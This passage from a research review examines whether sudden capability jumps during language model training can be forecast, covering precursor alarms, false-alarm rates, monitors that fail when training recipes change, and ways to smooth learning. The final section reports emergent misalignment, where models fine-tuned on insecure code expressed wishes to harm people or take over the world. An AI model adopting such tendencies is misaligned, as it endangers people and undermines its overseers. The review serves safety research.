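| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.00087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |

At first the model can learn only from the short tasks. Practising them makes each step more reliable, until the model can also learn from the 15-step tasks, which prepare it for the longest ones. Without tasks of intermediate length, the model must become almost perfect at the short ones before it can learn from the long ones. By then it has little left to learn from the short tasks, so progress stalls for a long time before the next jump.

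Huang and colleagues checked this by training models with 1.5 and 4 billion weights to multiply, testing them every 25 steps for 1,000 steps. When the smaller model was trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, it got more than 90% right within 100 steps. When it was trained on only five-digit numbers, it got none right in the whole run. In mixtures with small gaps between number lengths, it learned one length after another. With large gaps, it took much longer to learn the next length, and its accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

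Both papers compare these jumps to grokking, but in grokking the model has already fitted its training examples before the jump, whereas here it is still failing at them. This helps a monitor, because the developer is already grading hundreds of attempts at every step. Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment used 768 attempts per step, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have produced about four correct programs each time. A monitor could plot that rate on a logarithmic scale and perhaps see it climb from 0.1% to 1% before the jump. It would have to track difficult tasks separately, since Sun and colleagues warn that easier ones dominate the average, and it would still need other tests for skills that the developer isn't rewarding.

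### What is public about the largest models

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Du and colleagues used larger models, but tested them so infrequently during training that a transition as short as the induction-head one could easily have happened between two tests. Leading developers publish many scores for finished models but very little about how individual skills developed during training. Even the losses that OpenAI released in November 2026 compare different models and don't show what happened within each training run.

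The results from small models leave open whether very large models learn skills suddenly or gradually. Larger models learned elementary skills earlier, so in a very large run those jumps may all happen near the beginning. Skills that arrive later may depend on so many components that they improve gradually, or they may appear suddenly once the model learns the last missing component. Developers could test this with fairly little compute by applying Baherwani and colleagues' search to the saved checkpoints of a finished model.

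## Can a sudden gain be forecast within a single training run?

Someone monitoring a training run can use only the checkpoints saved so far to judge whether and when a skill will appear. Ecologists face a similar problem with lakes, forests and coral reefs that change abruptly, and they have tested some general warning signs on real data.

### Critical slowing down

As some systems approach a tipping point, they take longer to recover from small disturbances. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that this "critical slowing down" happens because the forces that return the system to its usual state weaken. If small disturbances die away at a rate λ, recovery takes about 1/|λ|, which grows as λ approaches zero at the tipping point. A clear lake that takes in more fertiliser each year might at first recover from a storm within a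 day, but need weeks shortly before it turns permanently murky.

The weather constantly disturbs the lake, so ecologists don't have to. When recovery is slow, the effects of successive disturbances add up, so the readings fluctuate more and each one is more like the one before. Suppose a fraction *a* of each day's deviation from normal remains the next day, and the weather adds new deviations with a variance of 1. The readings then have a variance of 1/(1 − *a*²).

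| Share of the deviation kept each day | Days to lose half of a disturbance | Variance of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

A monitor could look for the same pattern in a network's loss, but these signs have a poor record outside simulations. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most of the signs did no better than chance. Only 4 of the 18 records seemed to contain the kind of tipping point the theory describes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signs but never tip. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes simple model ecosystems that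 collapse without showing the usual signs. Even a correct sign shows only that a system is becoming less stable and doesn't indicate when it will change.

### Jumps between two stable states

Critical slowing down also requires the old state to lose its stability gradually. A comparable case is a ball in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond a ridge, on ground that shakes at random. If the first valley slowly flattens, the ball rolls back more and more slowly, and an observer can measure that. If the valley keeps its shape, the ball rolls back as fast as ever until an unusually strong run of shakes carries it over the ridge. Simulations in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* produced no consistent warning of such jumps when the noise was strong but constant.

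In the standard theory of these escapes, the chance of a jump within a time T is about 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is the average wait. If τ is 5,000 steps, the chance of a jump in the next 100 steps is about 2%, whether 10 or 10,000 steps have already passed without one. Even a monitor who understood the system perfectly could therefore give only the probability of a jump within a given period.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that grokking may work this way. The noise comes from training on small random batches of examples, and they expect the average wait to follow

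ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

where τ₀ is a constant and ΔE is the effective height of the ridge. T here is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) divided by the batch size. Suppose a network would take 10 epochs to escape with no ridge and takes 5,500 with one. Doubling the batch size would then raise the average wait to about three million epochs.

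They tested this on 170-weight linear networks that had two features to learn. From a random start, a network learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it from a checkpoint that had learned only one, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. The formula closely matched the length of this wait at different learning rates. However, they put the networks in the trap on purpose, so the experiment shows that a trap can produce a curve like grokking, but not that ordinary networks fall into one.

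### Signs that a network will generalise

The training loss is the easiest place to look for any early signs of grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. In a typical run, the network had fitted its training examples by step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000. The loss often oscillated early in runs that later generalised. To measure this, they filtered out the slow trend and calculated how much the loss varied around it in the first 400 steps. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the settings with strong early oscillations broadly matched those that generalised within 10,000 steps.

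This could give a warning after 4% of the run about whether the network will generalise, but not when. Because the grid compares runs with different settings, the oscillations may partly reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer already knows. High learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to generalisation. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports another early sign of whether a network will grok, a peak in the information that groups of neurons carry jointly.

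Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training examples matters. Take two random batches, A and B. Update a copy of the network on A and then B, and another copy on B and then A. If the loss surface is nearly flat around the current weights, the two copies end up almost identical. Xu's measure is

‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

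The numerator is the distance between the two copies' weights, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the two updates. The alarm goes off when the measure exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

Xu tried this on two tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. Xu found no usable warning in the twelfth command run. Changing the training to amplify the effect made networks generalise about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets, so the measure seems to have some causal connection with the skill. The same kind of change made no difference in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic.

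These are good hit rates, but they count only runs that generalised, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The alarm is also a poor guide to when the skill will arrive. At slow learning rates, the lead time was 90–97% of the time to generalisation, so the skill arrived at 10 to 33 times the step count of the alarm. For the fastest command runs, Xu's fitted formula gives a multiple of only about 2.3. After an alarm at step 1,000, a monitor might have to prepare for the skill to arrive anywhere between step 2,300 and step 33,000, unless earlier runs with the same settings narrowed the range.

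Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applies the mathematics of tipping points more directly. Yang attaches a simple program to the network that tries to sort its internal representations into clusters without labels. While the representations are close together, a single cluster describes them best, but once they spread out enough, that cluster becomes unstable and splits. This happens when β/β_c exceeds 1, where β measures how tight the program's clusters are and β_c is 1 divided by the representations' largest variance in any direction.

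In one arithmetic network, the ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before test accuracy moved. Knowing this doesn't help a monitor much, because the theory identifies only when the old state becomes unstable, and the visible change can follow almost immediately or thousands of steps later. Halving the weight decay made the wait about 2.3 times as long, and without weight decay none of three runs completed the change. The theory suggests that the ratio also crosses 1 in runs like those, which would make the crossing a false alarm.

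### Dates from the training settings

For one well-studied skill, researchers can estimate the date before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different batch sizes and context sizes, and recorded when induction heads began to form. They fitted this formula:

training steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

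B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage.

| Passages per batch | Tokens per passage | Predicted training step | Text read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million tokens |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million tokens |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million tokens |

With bigger batches, induction heads form in fewer training steps but only after the model has processed more text. Model size made no significant difference to when they formed. Predicted and observed formation times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, though this mainly shows how well the formula fits existing runs. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds, the formation times barely changed.

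That seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that models learned to copy text at very different times. This may be because the two groups measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the attention pattern of the best induction head, while Baherwani and colleagues checked whether a model could answer a particular prompt. Even if a head forms at the predicted time, how long it then takes to become useful for one prompt could vary.

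Training data can also indicate whether the skill will arrive at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed each time. Induction heads never formed when an earlier pair predicted the next token only 10% of the time, no matter how often tokens recurred.

A developer would find such a formula very useful for predicting when a dangerous skill will appear. But fitting one takes many runs in which the skill has already appeared, and it predicts that the skill will appear at the same point in every run with the same settings.

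### Stages without a named skill

The local learning coefficient might reveal a change that nobody has thought to test for. It comes from singular learning theory and measures how complex the network's current solution is. A low value means the weights can change in many ways without hurting performance. When ε is small, the volume of small weight changes that raise the loss by no more than ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ is 1/4.

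In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. They sampled weights near each checkpoint and measured how much higher the loss was there than at the checkpoint itself. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off.

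| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers. Hoogland and colleagues found that these heads had started to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. A monitor who recognised this could have had a warning.

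The coefficient didn't forecast a sudden gain by itself. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its curve before looking for plateaus, then searched for changes in the model that matched each stage. During training, a monitor can't tell whether a plateau is a pause or the end of development until the curve moves again. The researchers also expect only large changes to show up this clearly, so a narrow dangerous skill might not be visible in the curve.

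### Dating the skill run by run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) criticizes earlier researchers for never scoring their warnings as forecasts, with a date, an error range and a count of false alarms. Howe did this for induction, using the previous-token head as the precursor. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the induction circuit into five computations, and the previous-token head performs the first two.

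Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language containing repeated passages, changing only the seed between runs. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Howe counted the skill as learned when the model's advantage on repeated random text was at least 2 units of loss in two tests in a row. An advantage of 2 typically makes the right token about seven times as likely.

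In all 30 runs, the alarm came before the model learned the skill, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the steps it took to learn the skill. The models learned the skill in nearly the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be an exact match.

Howe also tested an alarm based on training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. It had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but a median lead time of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the skill appeared. Howe calls this "a nowcast, not a forecast". An alarm that goes off as the skill arrives can therefore rank the runs almost perfectly while giving little warning. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict when the jump would come (its correlation was −0.03).

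To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the runs to set a range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The skill arrived within that range in all 15 of the other runs. The runs were so similar, though, that forecasting was fairly easy. Someone who ignored the alarm and always guessed step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Using the alarm reduced the likely error to about 150 steps, which is a real improvement.

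Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new runs with different settings.

| What Howe changed | Arrivals within the forecast range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

In a blocked run, the model can't learn the skill, because the training text contains no repetition or the model has only one layer.

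### Why the gap is a fraction of the run

The fixed range passed both tests partly by luck, because neither test changed the models' learning speed much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the skill became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast of 975 steps would have been badly wrong in both cases.

The gap was much more stable as a share of the time the skill took to arrive. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the skill, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. The skill therefore arrived at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe noticed this pattern only after the runs had finished, so it had to be tested on new ones. The range was first fixed at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and the skill arrived within it in all five new runs, which used another learning rate. If an alarm came at step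 10,000, the skill would be expected at about step 11,900, and probably between steps 11,100 and 13,600.

If the same fraction held for a dangerous skill in a large model, developers would get more warning of a skill that arrived later in training. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, they would get about 38 hours' warning of a skill that arrived on day 10 and about 16 days' warning of one that arrived on the last day. A developer who needed three weeks to respond would have to pause the run no matter when the skill arrived. Nobody has explained the fraction, and Howe says it may differ for other skills or network designs.

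The results also suggest that this skill doesn't depend on a lucky escape of the kind Ersoy and Wiesner describe. If the timing in 30 runs depended only on such an escape, the longest wait would typically be more than 100 times the shortest. In Howe's runs, the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest to gain the skill. Smaller batches make training noisier, which should shorten the wait for an escape, but they lengthened it. An escape could still occur after a long period of steady preparation, but something that builds up predictably seems to take up most of the wait.

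### The jump in public models

Howe looked for the same order of events in Pythia. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the advantage on repeated text was 0.022, so the models had almost no copying skill. The previous-token score had already reached 0.37, well above the alarm level. At the next public checkpoint, near 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 and the skill was fully present. A monitor who tested only the skill would have had no warning at the earlier checkpoint.

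The precursor also appeared before the copying skill in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, at 1 billion tokens, had the precursor but not the skill. This supports the order of events in models Howe didn't train. It doesn't test the timing, because all five sets of Pythia models Howe examined jumped between the same two checkpoints, and there was only one run for each setting.

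### When the alarms failed

Howe also designed a language to defeat the alarm. In it, the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even when nothing repeats. Howe trained 10 models on this language in runs where they couldn't learn induction. The alarm went off in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400.

This is a serious problem for any monitor that relies on a precursor, because a component often has more than one use and large models learn from text in which many things are useful at once. A monitor might detect a component that helps find security flaws without showing that the model developed it to correct spelling in code.

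Howe's solution was to sound the alarm only if the precursor and some early copying behaviour appeared at the same test. This combined alarm never went off in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs where the skill arrived, the alarms came in the same order as the skill's arrival dates, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. But a monitor has to know which circuit and which behaviour to test for, and researchers can't yet identify both for most dangerous skills.

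Other monitors failed when the training recipe changed. Howe studied these in 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a monitor that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps of warning, or 60% of the delay, as long as the training method stayed the same. When Howe changed the training in ways that altered the size of the weights or the structure of the representations, the warning time collapsed for both this monitor and a simpler one based on the size of the weights. The changes disrupted the same measures that had prevented false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave at least 4,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms.

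On the arithmetic runs, no monitor could give useful warnings while keeping false alarms to 5%. Blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed before generalising. A label-free probe at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs. Howe found that the probe had mostly detected the change in the training method, not the coming skill. Xu and Yang would need to rule out the same mistake before anyone relied on their measures.

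Developers often change their training recipes, sometimes during a run, so these failed forecasts matter as much as the successful ones. Howe recommends retesting a monitor after any change that could affect how fast the model learns. For a large model, retesting could require many extra training runs.

The evidence for forecasts of when a gain will occur also comes from one author, Howe, who trained the models on a single consumer graphics card. The models had no more than two layers, and the forecasts covered one elementary skill whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before collecting the data and reported the ones that failed, which makes the results more credible. However, they may not apply to a model thousands of times larger.

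### How many false alarms to expect

Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate alarm in 33 blocked runs. These include runs on the language designed to defeat the precursor, so the result applies to the combined alarm and not to the precursor alone. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8.7%, because (1 − 0.087)^33 is about 5%.

A developer worried about many dangerous skills would need many monitors. If each of 20 independent monitors has a probability p of raising a false alarm during a run, the chance of at least one false alarm in that run is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

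| False-alarm rate of each monitor | Chance of at least one false alarm from 20 monitors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 8.7% | 84% |

At the highest rate, a run would average 1.7 false alarms. If each one meant a two-day pause, a 100-day run would lose about three and a half days, which most developers could probably accept. They would have more trouble telling which alarms were correct. Suppose one of the 20 skills appears and its monitor always detects it. The other 19 monitors would average about 1.65 false alarms, so only around 38% of all alarms would be correct.

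The calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. If several rely on the same component, they may all go off together, which would leave more runs free of false alarms but make the false alarms that do occur more convincing. The calculation also assumes that the 33 runs represent the ways a skill can fail to develop. Howe built them in only a few ways, and the precursor went from no false alarms to 10 out of 10 when the language changed.

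To keep the chance of any false alarm from 20 monitors below 5%, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.26%. Showing with 95% confidence that each monitor meets that limit would take nearly 1,200 blocked runs without a false alarm from it. That is possible with models as small as Howe's, but a developer training a very large model can't afford even a few blocked copies of the run.

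## Can training be made smoother, and would that help a monitor?

If sudden gains are hard to forecast, developers could try to prevent them by changing how the model learns. Several groups have made small networks learn a skill sooner, later, more abruptly or more gradually by changing the size of the weights, the model's attention or the training data. They usually did this to find out what causes the jumps, and many of the experiments measured only how long the plateau before a jump lasts. A more gradual rise would help a monitor, but shortening the plateau doesn't guarantee one.

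### Changing the size of the weights

Liu and colleagues, who produced grokking by enlarging a network's starting weights, also explain why this works. For each overall size of the weights, they trained a network to the lowest training loss it could reach and recorded the test loss that went with it. Training loss was high for very small weights and close to zero for anything larger. Test loss was lowest at a middle size and rose on either side. A network that starts with overly large weights can therefore fit its training examples straight away, and it generalises only after something shrinks the weights. If weight decay alone does this, the wait in training steps is about

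ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

where w₀ is the starting size, w_c is the size at which the network generalises, η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the weight decay. For a network that starts at twice the right size with a learning rate of 0.001, the wait is about 690 steps if γ is 1 and 6,900 if γ is 0.1.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to create delays in tasks that don't have them with ordinary starting weights. They trained one network to judge film reviews, using only 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the usual size. It fitted those reviews within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalise until about step 1,000. Another network, which predicted a property of molecules and had starting weights three times the usual size, improved sharply on unseen molecules only around step 10,000.

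Conversely, they almost eliminated the delay in a transformer trained to add modulo 113. They started it with slightly smaller weights than usual and rescaled the weights after every update so that their overall size never changed. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

This makes ordinary tests more trustworthy, because the test score no longer lags far behind what the network has learned. But it doesn't guarantee a gradual rise, since both can still rise steeply together. It also removes a period in which a monitor could detect hidden progress, which lasted about 8,000 epochs when Nanda and colleagues studied the same arithmetic task. The method may offer little for large language models, as Liu and colleagues had seen no clear grokking in them.

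### Steering the model's attention

Language models seem to learn some skills abruptly because they must first learn which tokens matter. Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* by training a one-layer transformer to add each of 16 numbers to the number before it, modulo 17. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the right numbers rose noticeably.

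Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention during training. Multiplying it by ten at the correct positions made the model learn the task sooner, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last much longer. They also gave a new model the finished attention and embedding weights and trained only the remaining layers, which removed the plateau. Giving it the finished layers that process each token after attention didn't help.

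Baherwani and colleagues adapted this intervention for a harder puzzle, in which the model sees a row of 16 random bits and has to predict a second row. Each bit in the second row depends on whether the number of ones among a few particular bits in the first row is odd or even. When each answer depended on three bits, the loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came when the model learned which bits mattered for one more answer. Adding a constant to the model's raw attention scores at the correct positions made the loss fall smoothly, almost from the first step. When each answer depended on eight bits, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the added constant finished learning in fewer than 1,000.

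The smoothed curve looked much like one of the original drops moved to the start of training. So the intervention gave a monitor no extra time, and the skill arrived sooner. Noticing the smoothness also depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. At Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, a smooth rise lasting 500 steps looks like a jump.

### What makes learning abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues found that how hard the right attention pattern was to learn depended largely on context length and sparsity, the share of the context that matters for each answer. With rows of eight bits, the model could learn the puzzle at any sparsity. With 16 bits, it struggled most when about half of them mattered. With 32 bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless an answer depended on a single bit or on all of them.

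One reason may be the number of possible patterns. There is one way to choose all 32 bits and 32 ways to choose one, but about 601 million ways to choose 16.

In their experiment with coloured cells, longer rows also made learning more abrupt. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right cells, though, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the row length.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified model that has to find one relevant token among T and learn what to do with it. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it, and the model learns very little about how to use that token. As it learns a little, attending to the token becomes more worthwhile, and the extra attention then speeds up the learning. This feedback produces a plateau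 followed by a sudden drop in loss. The time needed to leave the plateau is about

(T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d)

where d is how many numbers describe each token and ε is the fractional fall in loss that counts as leaving. In simulations, making the context four times as long made the plateau about four times as long. Repeating the relevant token four times within the context cancelled the effect.

The same trends held in ordinary transformers, but the numbers differed. In one task, a context four times as long made the plateau about three times as long. In another, the model read pairs of symbols and had to recall one symbol's partner, which requires an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. Repeating symbols within the context made the skill arrive up to four times sooner, but with too much repetition the models learned shortcuts, such as picking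 the most frequent partner, that failed on ordinary examples.

If these results carry over to large models, smoothing is therefore most needed for skills that require a model to find a few details in a long document. Developers are also least likely to know the right attention pattern for these skills.

### Suppressing or encouraging a precursor

The experiment closest to real language training is about grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Its loss dropped steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. Some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model's score jumped on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The changes in the attention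 heads and the test score were still sudden when the researchers used continuous measures.

To find out whether the attention structure caused the grammatical skill, Chen and colleagues added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

The extra term uses the largest attention weight between the two words in each linked pair. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers used parsing software to find the linked words in Wikipedia, so the method relied on people already knowing a lot about grammar. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

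| Attention structure | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Language-understanding score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Encouraging the attention structure improved the loss early in training but made the final model much worse at everything except grammar. Suppressing the structure for the first 3,000 steps, with λ at 0.001, improved the loss slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. But suppression didn't make learning smoother, because the jump in attention structure came earlier and was larger than usual.

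Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump and eventually removed it. The models without the jump still had a different sudden break in their loss, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think this was a competing strategy that the grammatical structure normally holds back. Lifting the suppression during that break produced the worst models on every measure. This is a concern for developers who plan to respond to an alarm by changing the training settings, because the middle of a jump may be the worst time to do it.

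The model with permanent suppression never showed the usual jump in attention structure, but it kept about 70% of the usual gain over guessing on the grammar test, where guessing would score 0.50. If this had been a dangerous skill, a monitor that watched only for the structure would have missed a model with most of the ability.

### Thresholds in the training data

A developer can also change how abruptly a model learns by changing its data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. Earlier work had found that when models train only on facts like those in the biographies, the amount they can store grows in proportion to their size. With the mixture, this smooth relationship disappeared. Models with 410 million weights learned almost none of the biographical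 facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%.

Longer training didn't remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights had still learned almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so marking answers as right or wrong can't explain it.

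Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it wherever it reduces the loss most. If the loss on web text falls as C + AM^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the model should start to store facts only when

r × p > (1 − r) × αAM^(−α−1)

Here r is the share of biographies in the mixture, p is how often each fact appears within them, and A, C and α are constants. The left side is the benefit of giving slightly more capacity to facts, and the right side is the benefit of giving it to web text. Because the right side shrinks as models grow, larger models learn rarer facts. In a test with 10,000 biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

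This makes the threshold fairly predictable across model sizes, even though knowledge of a given fact is not. It also means that a small model is a poor guide to what a larger one will learn from the same text. A developer might leave a little dangerous material in the training data because a small model learned nothing from it, and then find that a larger model did.

Small changes to the data can move a model across the threshold. In one experiment, models trained on a random 56% of the biographies learned about 40% of the facts in the full set, but models trained on 62% learned almost none, because each biography then appeared too rarely. In another, Gu and colleagues rewrote facts from Wikipedia biographies in a very compact form and added them to the data without increasing the biographies' overall share. Models then learned up to 20 times as many facts. These changes moved the threshold,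 but the results don't suggest that they made it less sharp. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in real text, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency, though each fact could still have its own threshold.

All these thresholds concern the mixture or the size of the model. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent for training steps, also using invented biographies. The model first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common, then reached a plateau before learning facts about particular people. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. It was shorter if some people appeared much more often than others or if training began with a smaller group, though too much imbalance made the model overfit. The plateau disappeared when the researchers supplied attention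 patterns from a model that had already learned the task.

### Would smoother learning help a monitor?

The best argument for smoothing is that it would produce models with part of a skill. A monitor could fit a curve to their scores, and researchers could study them and test safeguards on them before a stronger model existed. After a jump, the developer may have only a checkpoint that can't do the task and one that does it well. Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on gradual progress across generations of models, and smoother training runs might offer some of the same benefits within a generation.

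Smoother training may be most practical in reinforcement learning, because the developer chooses the tasks. In Huang and colleagues' multiplication experiments, models learned to multiply numbers of one length after another when the gaps between lengths were small. The developer needs tasks with a range of difficulty, but doesn't have to understand the circuit that solves them.

However, smoothing can also give a model a skill that it would not otherwise have learned in that run. In the same experiments, the models never learned the hardest multiplications when the gaps were large, and Baherwani and colleagues' model made almost no progress on some puzzles until they biased its attention. Gaining a skill this way is good for the developer's products, but counterproductive for safety if the skill is dangerous.

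The more precise methods also require knowledge that people monitoring a model rarely have. Biasing a model's attention towards the right tokens requires knowing which tokens those are, and Chen and colleagues needed a full grammatical analysis of their text. A developer who understood a dangerous skill that well could build a monitor for its precursor, as Howe did for induction heads, without helping the model learn the skill.

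A less specific method is to train the model on artificial data first. In a small trial by Baherwani and colleagues, language models trained this way tended to learn earlier to repeat words from the prompt, but they didn't consistently learn earlier to continue numbered lists. The trial measured when the models learned these skills and didn't show that they learned them more gradually.

Smoothing may also remove signs a monitor could have used. During the plateau, Gopalani and Hu's models tended to repeat the same token, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly identical, with an average similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. Both signs faded as the attention improved. When the researchers multiplied the correct attention by ten from the start, the similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. Pythia and OLMo models show the same two signs early in pretraining, so losing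 them could matter beyond toy tasks. Smoothing also changes the training recipe, which can make existing monitors fail.

A gradual rise would also give developers more room to argue about when to act. If a model's success rate on a dangerous task rose steadily from zero on day 20 of a run to 90% on day 40, a developer with a limit of 10% would act on day 22, and one with a limit of 50% on day 31. Over those nine days, a company under commercial pressure could keep finding reasons to raise its limit. If the rate instead jumped from 1% to 90% between two tests, both developers would have to act on the same day, although the model would already have the skill by then.

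None of these experiments tested whether smoothing improves forecasts. Gu and colleagues came closest when they forecast how long a model would take to learn 40% of the facts in the biographies. They fitted a curve to mixtures with at least 30% biographies and extended it to smaller shares. At 25%, the model took more than 2.9 times as long as the curve predicted. This shows that a threshold can ruin an extrapolation, but they didn't repeat the forecast after changing the data to remove the threshold.

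Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of models that differ only in the smoothing method. Forecasters would see the early checkpoints from each pair and predict the date the skill would appear before seeing the rest. The researchers could then compare the forecast errors, the lead time in days and the quality of the finished models. They would also need to include runs in which the skill never appears, to count false alarms, and record how often smoothing led a model to learn something that its partner never did.

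## Do harmful tendencies also appear suddenly?

A model may be able to do something harmful without being inclined to do it. Capability tests measure only the ability. A tendency is what the model does when the prompt leaves it a choice, such as whether to admit that it failed or invent a result. In deliberate misuse, a person can supply the bad intention, so the model's capability matters most. But a model needs both the capability and the tendency to cause harm nobody asked for, so monitors have to track both. Tendencies may change faster than capabilities, because training only has to redirect what the model can already do.

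### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then began to answer unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

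The effect is less common than its fame suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did with one. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, they also trained a copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference between the two. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI model rated the answers from 0 to 10. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the friend with a gun.

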